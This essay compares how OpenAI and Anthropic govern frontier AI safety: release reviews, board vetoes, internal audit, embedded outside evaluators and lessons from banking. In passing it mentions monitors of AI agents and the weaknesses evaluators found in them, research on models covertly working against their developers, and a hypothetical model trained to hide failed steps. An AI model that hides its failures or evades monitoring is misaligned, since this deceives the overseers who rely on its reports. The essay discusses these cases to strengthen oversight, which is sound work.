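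According to GovAI's researchers, Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a crossing could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. OpenAI's framework creates the same incentive. OpenAI's main protection is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company did this with Astra in August 2026.

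A critic of version 2 raised another problem in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it generally doesn't specify how sure anyone has to be that they do, so the critic concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". Judging by the text, the objection seems right, because two reviewers could agree on every test result, apply the same wording and still reach opposite recommendations.

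### What can OpenAI's directors halt?

Appendix B lets the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) follow the process, review decisions and demand reports from management, but only the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI wrote these rules before its October 2025 restructuring, when the nonprofit foundation and the company did not yet have separate boards. The appendix therefore doesn't specify which board could now reverse a launch.

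OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in that restructuring are stronger evidence of the committee's power. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that the committee has the authority to halt the release of new AI systems if it finds them unsafe. Kolter, the committee's chair, thought the agreements largely confirmed its existing powers, though he described those powers more mildly, as an ability to request delays.

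The SSC's power over releases can fairly be called a veto. On paper, halting a release is different from requesting a halt, and if management could refuse a request, the committee would only be advising. But a request from a body that can halt the release is hard to refuse, and the company would gain little by forcing a formal order. The SSC does not have to approve each launch, so a model is released if the committee does nothing.

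The SSC's veto covers more kinds of harm than the SAG's review. Version 2 of the framework deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. If OpenAI built a chatbot that encouraged some lonely users to harm themselves, the SAG might have no formal role under the framework, but the SSC could still stop the release.

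O'Brien's account of the agreements covers only releases, and it is unclear whether the committee could also stop a training run or the internal use of a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or could have little effect on what happens. Kolter later testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, which is some evidence that the directors took the commitments seriously.

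| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Experts who draft the Risk Report; staff and trusted outsiders who criticise it | SAG, with any outside experts it consults |
| Approve | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and the LTBT when marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
| Veto | No separate veto in the policy; the board has its ordinary authority over the chief executive | SSC, over releases; under Appendix B, the board can reverse decisions |
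| Receive information | Board and LTBT, promptly after approval; at least 200 employees, who see the full Risk Report | SSC, which can also demand reports; employees who ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation |

### Heron narrowly fails a test

Suppose the makers of Heron, the imaginary model, decide before testing its biology filter that it will pass if testers get dangerous answers past it no more than twice in 1,000 attempts. Two weeks before launch, the testers get past it three times.

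Three successes in 1,000 attempts are weak evidence about whether the filter meets a limit of two. If the attempts were independent, a filter that let through two in 1,000 on average would fail this test about 32% of the time, and a worse filter that let through three in 1,000 on average would pass about 42% of the time. With 10,000 attempts and a limit of 20, the worse filter would pass less than 4% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that works once will often work again, but a bigger test would still be much more informative, though it might take longer than two weeks.

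If Heron were Anthropic's model, the experts would include the failure in their risk assessment, and the chief executive and the RSO would decide what to do about it. They would probably first compare the filter with Anthropic's existing protections. Anthropic has committed, whatever its rivals do, to keep its filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen questions and answers for dangerous content. If Heron's filter fell below that standard, a launch would break the policy. If it met the standard, the limit of two would be only an internal target, and they could decide that monitoring and account bans made up for the extra failure.

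The RSO could refuse to approve the launch until the bigger test was done. The chief executive might reply that rival models already answer the same biology questions, so one more leaky filter would add little danger. If that argument became a major part of the case in a Risk Report, Anthropic would need explicit approval from the board and the trust, which could easily take more than two weeks. The rule therefore gives an executive in a hurry good reason to defend the filter on its own merits, which is probably a useful side effect.

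If Heron were OpenAI's model, the result would go into the Safeguards Report. The SAG could ask for the 10,000 attempts, or recommend releasing Heron on time with its biology features limited to vetted scientists. Since the SAG is instructed to favour targeted demands, the second option looks more likely. The chief executive could accept that advice, reject it and launch as planned, or decide before the group had finished. If the launch went ahead in full, OpenAI's compliance document would still require the company to record why the remaining risk was acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date.

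The SSC could ask for a delay, but only if it knew about the problem in time. Appendix B gives the committee general visibility but does not require management to report a disagreement with the SAG before a launch. Employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, so news of an override could spread inside the company and reach the directors, though perhaps not within two weeks.

At either company, the most likely result is probably a partial launch rather than a delay. A restricted release lets the product team keep its date and keeps most users away from the ability with the weakest safeguard. OpenAI planned something like this for Astra. Only a small group of testers would start with access for advanced cybersecurity work, and wider access for defenders would follow. The compromise works well when a company can separate the dangerous ability from the rest of the model. It would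 not work if Heron had narrowly failed a test of whether it deceives its users, because it could deceive them in any task.

### What happens before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic built their reviews mainly around public launch. That made sense when the main worry was misuse by outsiders, almost none of whom can use a model before its release. It works less well for models that can act on their own through software tools, because they can cause harm from inside the company before launch. The serious incidents of July 2026 arose during internal testing, before any launch review, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes in OpenAI's case.

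Version 2 of OpenAI's framework covers some internal use. The review applies to important agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance what models can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. A model with "High" hacking ability needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment. The other two categories are less strict. A model with "High" biological ability needs strong security during development, but its safeguards against misuse only have to be ready by public release. A model that is "High" at speeding up AI research needs only the security controls, even though it would mainly be used inside the company.

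At the stricter "Critical" level, a model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Version 2 requires the company to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, it introduced stricter controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

OpenAI has added checks on internal use since the summer. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and required a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. This closes much of the gap in principle. But OpenAI wrote that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, which leaves it unclear whether either body has to see them. It also did not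 say who approves a move from research to internal use. The compliance document covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

OpenAI's clearest rule for stopping an activity applies during training. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The staff on duty make this decision. By contrast, the chief executive can go ahead with a launch even if the SAG has unresolved doubts.

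Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover internal models that could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An internal model doesn't have to be covered just because it is better at helping with biological weapons. Once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, but it doesn't have to stop using the model in the meantime. Later Risk Reports must also consider whether decisions to deploy such models between reports still appear reasonable.

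GovAI's researchers welcomed the coverage of internal models, and wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They were praising transparency, and much of what the policy requires for internal models is an explanation after the fact. The August 2026 Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment, but the policy itself specifies only that the RSO must approve relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on model training and capability tests, so the trustees may learn about a risky internal model well before the public does. They can ask for an outside review of the Risk Report, but the policy doesn't let them order Anthropic to stop using the model.

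## What would independent checking consist of, and do AI companies have it?

The directors and trustees who oversee frontier AI companies know mostly what executives tell them. Independent checkers would give them another source of information by finding out whether the company's safety rules work in practice and reporting to the board instead of to the managers they check. AI companies have some of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have staff who question the people building the models, and in autumn 2026 both agreed to let outside researchers work inside the company. Judging by AI companies' published frameworks, the main thing missing is an internal audit department that covers AI safety.

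### The three lines model

The usual design for independent checking is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. Product teams must manage the risks they create. A risk function advises the product teams and challenges their decisions. Internal audit checks the work of both. Most listed companies use some version of the model, but in 2023 the big technology companies and the AI laboratories did not appear to.

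In an AI company, the people who train and ship models would be responsible for the risks. A research lead would answer for one project, that lead's manager for a wider area, and the chief scientist or chief technology officer for everything below. It is better for one executive to hold that top responsibility, because two can each leave a problem to the other. These managers would report to the board on the risks they had found and how well they were controlling those risks.

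The risk function would have its own head, a chief risk officer, and staff who know the law, the methods of risk management or how to test for dangerous abilities. They would write procedures, train researchers and look for flaws in the researchers' assessments. The chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so that the chief executive couldn't easily keep a warning from the directors. Lawyers and compliance staff belong in this group if they only advise, but not if they are responsible for making the company comply, because they are then responsible for managing a risk, as a product team is.

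Internal audit is a permanent department whose head reports to the board's audit committee. A company's audit of itself counts as internal audit only if the department doing it is independent of management. Directors work part-time, and internal auditors give them someone inside the company whose career doesn't depend on the executives.

The model is meant to catch several kinds of failure, the simplest of which is a gap between teams. To test Heron, the imaginary AI model from earlier, its makers need a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. The biology testers might assume that the security team is guarding this version, while the security team assumes that the testers are. Naming an owner for each risk should expose the gap, and if it doesn't, an auditor who checks the access records will. Auditors can also find procedures that look sound when written down but that staff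 skip, and tell the board about problems that executives would rather not disclose.

OpenAI and Anthropic fit the model awkwardly. At OpenAI, Saachi Jain's safety staff do much of the work of a risk function, but since the merger of July 2026 they have been in the same organisation as the people whose models they question. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has duties from all three lines. Approving deployments is a risk owner's job, interpreting the policy suits a risk function, and hearing complaints about breaches is closer to an auditor's work. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) could not tell from Anthropic's policy whether the officer was supposed to make the decisions or challenge them.

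Blurred duties are also one of the best-known weaknesses of the three lines model. When several groups are in charge of a risk, each can assume another has dealt with it, and the company feels safer than it is. The extra layers cost money and slow decisions, and a risk function can complete every form without ever changing a decision. It may lack the skill to challenge a specialist, or sit too close to the people making the profits. It also sees only what the product teams choose to show it, and may not realise this. Internal auditors often arrive after the damage is done, and some end up siding with management.

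Nobody seems to have tested properly whether the model reduces risk, though there is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. But an audit could make managers feel safer without preventing accidents. Banks with risk functions and auditors still failed in 2008, which counts a little against the model, although some of them may have run it badly. The case for using it in AI companies therefore rests mostly on plausibility. That case is fairly strong, because the gaps the model is meant to find are real and nobody else has the job of looking for them.

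### What would an internal audit examine?

Model tests measure what a model can do and how well its filters hold up, but they can't show whether the right person read the results in time. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors should look at the model, the systems around it and the company's decisions.

An audit of the systems would cover who can access the model's weights and unreleased models, whether the logs record what they should, and whether the response team could contain an incident. An audit of decisions would examine whether the right people made them, with the right information and under the company's own rules. For Heron, an auditor would check the dates in the launch file to see whether staff chose the limit of two failures in 1,000 before they saw the result, and whether the chief executive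 had the safety report when approving the launch.

An auditor could, for example, test compliance with OpenAI's 30-minute rule on security alerts during training by picking 40 past alerts at random and checking whether staff met the time limit for each. If staff had mishandled one alert in ten, the chance of the sample including at least one mishandled alert would be about 98.5% (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). If they had mishandled one in a hundred, the chance would be only about 33%. This kind of audit is good at finding frequent lapses but much worse at finding a rare one, which could be the one that matters.

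Gomez and colleagues also explain why no single kind of audit is enough. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but it left known security flaws unpatched and attackers used them. Equifax could have done well in an audit of its governance documents alone. An audit of Heron's monitoring might show that the company would catch people who got past the filter, but not how often people get past it.

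Audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence of danger. They are also the most expensive, slow releases the most and go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new methods. Auditors can examine governance cheaply through interviews and documents, and their findings last longer because governance changes more slowly. These rankings are the judgement of Gomez and colleagues, not measurements, but they seem right. They suggest starting with governance, where an audit costs least and companies learn least from their existing tests.

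Timing is a harder problem, because companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. An annual audit would therefore miss two or three releases between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about as long as Heron's makers have between the end of training and launch. So internal audit can't easily be a step in each release review, but it can check between launches whether the reviews are working, which benefits the next launch. More frequent audits would take time from the same safety staff who run the tests, and automated checks would need expensive monitoring systems that somebody else would have to check.

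The other main drawback is the risk of exposing sensitive information. An auditor needs to interview staff and read incident records to learn how people really behave under pressure, and needs the model's logs to see whether technical controls work. This is also the information that a thief or rival would most like to have. In-house auditors keep it inside the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself, and few people understand both auditing and AI. If the company recruits its auditors from its safety teams, they may end up auditing controls they designed. An outside firm is quicker to set up, but it would have to see a lot of sensitive material, and it may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in specialists when needed and decides how much each one sees.

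### What does the law ask for?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes close to asking for the three lines model. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Code's eighth commitment is about who is responsible for systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company that signs must assign four jobs:

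- oversight of how the company manages the risk, which suits a board
- ownership of the risk, which suits the managers who build the models
- support and monitoring, which suits a risk function
- assurance that the whole process is adequate, which suits internal audit

The company must also give these people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can question decisions and report concerns. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company must document who does the checking and report the results to its board or an equivalent body, but can choose how to organise the work. An internal audit department would meet the requirement, and an outside firm might too.

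California's SB 53 relies on publication. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. The framework has to describe the company's governance practices and its use of outside assessors, but the company decides what those are. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. In the invented example of Heron, a two-week delay cost $10 million in sales, ten times the maximum fine for one violation. The law also gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, because a framework with fewer specific commitments is harder to violate.

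New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither state requires a company to have an internal audit department.

### How do companies score on governance?

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the criterion, 50% means a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. Firm promises score better than phrases such as "we may consider". Governance counts for a quarter of the overall score, and the rest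 covers how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap between what companies promise and what some rival already promises is larger for governance than for any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can copy audit departments and risk officers from older industries, while good methods for measuring the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet.

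| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 38% | 25% | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
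| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft did best because its framework mentions independent internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors examine AI risks and safeguards or only check that staff followed procedure. Large, older companies already have departments that audit their finances, so they would only need to extend that work to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic may have to create an audit department.

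The scores depend much more on companies' documents than on their conduct. Google DeepMind came close to the bottom on governance despite its two safety councils. Version 2.0 of its framework named them, but version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may be working as before, but an outsider can no longer hold the company to using them. A company with a good document can also behave badly. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where those results would have appeared.

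A high score doesn't mean a practice is well designed, either. OpenAI got 90% for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), although the chief executive can decide without it. Stelling and colleagues set out to check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment would work. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came second on governance. The Anthropic row describes a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

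Other indexes use wider evidence and get different results. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six areas and covers safety research and model cards as well as frameworks. It rates Google DeepMind well above Meta, according to Stelling and colleagues, whose own overall scores put Meta one point ahead. The broader index is probably the better guide to which company does more for safety, while Stelling and colleagues' narrower scores are more useful for judging what a company could be caught breaking.

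### Reviews by outsiders

OpenAI says it uses outside testers partly to protect against "self-confirmation". Outside testers have mostly worked on models, but Anthropic has also asked outsiders to check its rules and its reasoning.

In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues rated, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures. The review would not cover whether the results were any good. In Heron's case, such a reviewer could confirm that the two executives had received a risk assessment before they approved the launch, even if the assessment was poor.

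Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports go further, because the reviewers judge the argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use inside the company. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions, and because METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. The report's conclusion may still be true, but Anthropic bases decisions on these arguments, and a reviewer with no stake in the launch found a weak one that the company's own process had let through.

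METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that Anthropic's report depended substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had received through other work with the company. Without that access, METR could hardly have judged whether the evidence supported the report's claims.

The review appeared about three months after the report. METR's *Updates* shows that its reviews of two sections of the August report followed in October and November. Reviews like these can improve the next report, but they come too late to affect decisions the company has already made.

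*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an outside check deserves. At level 1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 4, they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that level 1 was the highest anyone had achieved. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, with level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and an examination of the company as a whole. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

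Their proposal would also make audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If Heron's makers replaced its biology filter, an audit that assumed the old filter would lapse automatically. To keep auditors honest, they want disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body that checks the auditors. Several of them work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they would gain from a bigger market. Their point about independence still holds, and the rules would also apply to their own employers.

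### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access to a company's internal tools and staff. OpenAI tried this on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and the safety group Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several new weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not reveal it on their own. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses in its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

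In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the accord includes independent assessment of safety controls.

Anthropic's programme began on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them in public without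 revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In return, METR keeps the team separate, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for independent evaluators, and METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the bottom tier work on narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. A claim that "independent evaluators" have examined Claude can therefore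 refer to very different levels of access and freedom to publish.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, gives the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like a contractor than an auditor.

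Critics mostly object to the limits on access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff Slack messages. Conversations with staff matter because an assessor can only ask for a document after learning that it exists. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer who wanted to warn someone quietly about Heron's filter would probably avoid that route, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

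The outside assessors are also limited in what they can publish. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't tell the public its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

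OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Both points are fair, but they don't address the complaint that Altman had promised something else. Apollo's four months were much more than OpenAI had allowed before, and Apollo called the project an ambitious first step.

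The commentator thezvi makes a more basic criticism, that none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which is where an internal auditor would start. OpenAI's assessors may learn a lot about whether its models misbehave, but very little about whether the Safety Advisory Group sees the right evidence or how often executives overrule it. By the standard of Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI's programme probably falls short of level 2, because it gives deep access on a few questions but doesn't assess the company as a whole. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer, because METR's right to publish extends to the company's practices.

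Even at Anthropic, the assessors' independence has limits. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but it acknowledges that they have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell model use. It also needs their cooperation to do its work. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have agreed to commit at least $1 billion each to developing new safeguards. Clubic reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators not to depend on it financially, and the agreement with Accenture is in tension with that requirement.

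Anthropic compares its embedded team with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its own examiner, METR. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because just reading its internal documents would take most of their time. His firm sells security services, so he has some interest in the answer, but he is right that six people have limited time, and they will have to choose a few questions even though they can ask anyone anything.

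The announced terms don't give any of these assessors the power to delay a launch. If METR or Apollo found a fault in Heron two weeks before release, it could tell the company at once and the public later, and the chief executive would still decide whether to ship.

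## Does it matter whom the safety chief reports to?

Whom the safety chief reports to probably matters, but who sets the safety reviewers' pay and whether a launch needs their agreement seem to matter more. Most of the evidence comes from banks, spaceflight and aviation, because AI companies have tried different arrangements for only a few years and nobody seems to have compared the results.

When Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, merged safety and research in July 2026, he argued that safety staff would take part in decisions about a model from the start instead of acting as a final checkpoint before launch, according to The Next Web. Suppose a safety researcher sits with the team training Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, and notices in the second week that the reward for finishing tasks is teaching Heron to hide failed steps. The team can change the reward that afternoon. A separate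 department might find the same fault only after training, when the company would have to retrain the model, add a safeguard or delay the launch. Engineers also tell colleagues things they wouldn't put in a report for another department, and they take criticism more seriously from someone who understands their code.

The case for a separate reporting line to the chief executive or the board concerns the same researcher a few months later, when the person who decides the researcher's bonus, computing time and next project is also responsible for Heron's launch date. Even without any threat, the researcher may describe a filter that failed its test as "close to target", or raise the problem once and let it drop. If the researcher persists, the objection goes first to a manager who has a reason not to pass it on.

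*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews what AI developers could learn from past disasters. It lists four things a critic inside an organisation needs: independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Without them, it argues, a critic may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. Embedded staff have the best information, while staff with a separate reporting line have more independence and protection. Supporters of the two arrangements disagree mostly about which gives more influence.

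### Banks in the 2007–2008 crisis

Banks are a useful comparison because their risk managers also have to object to things that make money, and because the financial crisis tested hundreds of banks at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used six facts to build an index of the strength of each bank's risk management. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average. Their main measure of risk was "tail risk",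 the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns in 2007 and 2008. The link with tail risk also held from 1995 to 2010. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, which would reduce an average bad-day loss from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

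The index doesn't include the reporting line, though, so the study can't show that risk officers should report to the board. Ellul and Yerramilli came closest to testing this when they compared the officer's relative pay with the quality of the board committee. In the crisis years, lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with a good committee, while higher profits were associated with a well-paid officer. This suggests that attentive directors make a difference, whoever reports to them.

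Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected 2006 data on 372 American banks, including details of the reporting line for 85 of the larger ones. They compared the share returns of those 85 from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank among them lost 26% of its value. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement.

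These effects are very large, but only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks in either group could have changed the estimates a lot, and a larger sample would probably show smaller differences.

Aebi and colleagues' estimates also imply that a bank with a risk committee did worse than a bank without one unless the committee met at least seven times a year. The average committee met about four times.

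Neither study can fully separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the kind of bank that chose it. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more status, even if the officer prevents nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks. To get closer to cause and effect, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had improved theirs after 1998, and the relationship with tail risk remained. That method makes the generous assumption that banks of similar size had nothing else in common that affected their later risk. They think the structure and the kind of bank each explain part of the relationship.

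The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test by requiring American banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that had to change because of the law with banks that already complied. It found no sign that either the committee or the officer reduced risk, and weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it, although risk fell across the industry after the law passed.

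This result counts against the idea that a regulator can make a company safer by prescribing its organisation chart. It is weaker evidence about the reporting line, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whom the new officers actually reported to. They had also planned to compare banks just above and just below the $50 billion threshold, but Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) later explained that too few banks were close enough to run that test for risk officers.

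A risk officer could even do harm. Kim Pernell and two colleagues studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest kinds of derivatives, according to the University of Toronto. Pernell argues that risk managers had lost influence in the calm 1990s and regained it by promising to increase profits for a given level of risk. Trading managers may also have policed themselves less once somebody else had the job, an effect that *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) calls "organizational licensing". An AI company could have both problems if its safety chief gained influence by helping products ship and its engineers came to regard safety as the chief's responsibility.

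### Separate pay and the power to say no

The most convincing bank study, *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), analysed about 76,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent and its risk managers a fixed salary. Loan officers could approve safe-looking applications alone, but riskier ones needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009 the bank lowered the threshold, so some kinds of loan that loan officers had been able to approve alone now needed a risk manager's approval.

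Berg compared loans just above and below the threshold, and loans before and after it moved. Involving a risk manager cut defaults by more than half. In one group of borrowers, 5.3% of the loans that officers approved alone defaulted. The rate was 1.8% for loans that were larger relative to the value of the house and needed a risk manager's approval. Because the bank chose the threshold and then changed it, Berg could rule out that careful people had simply chosen careful procedures. He also checked whether loan officers had altered the figures they entered to avoid review, and the result remained.

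The bank in Berg's study gave its risk managers separate pay and the final decision on risky loans. The study doesn't show what would have happened if they had kept both but reported to someone else. But it supports the main worry about embedded safety staff, that people judge risk differently when their rewards depend on the volume of business. Many of the failures the risk managers prevented were ordinary. In one example, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, and nobody had budgeted for the work.

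The lesson only partly applies to AI. The bank made thousands of similar decisions and learned within two years which loans had gone bad. An AI company makes a handful of major release decisions a year, and the harm it most wants to prevent may never have happened before.

### What did NASA change after Columbia?

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, considered NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

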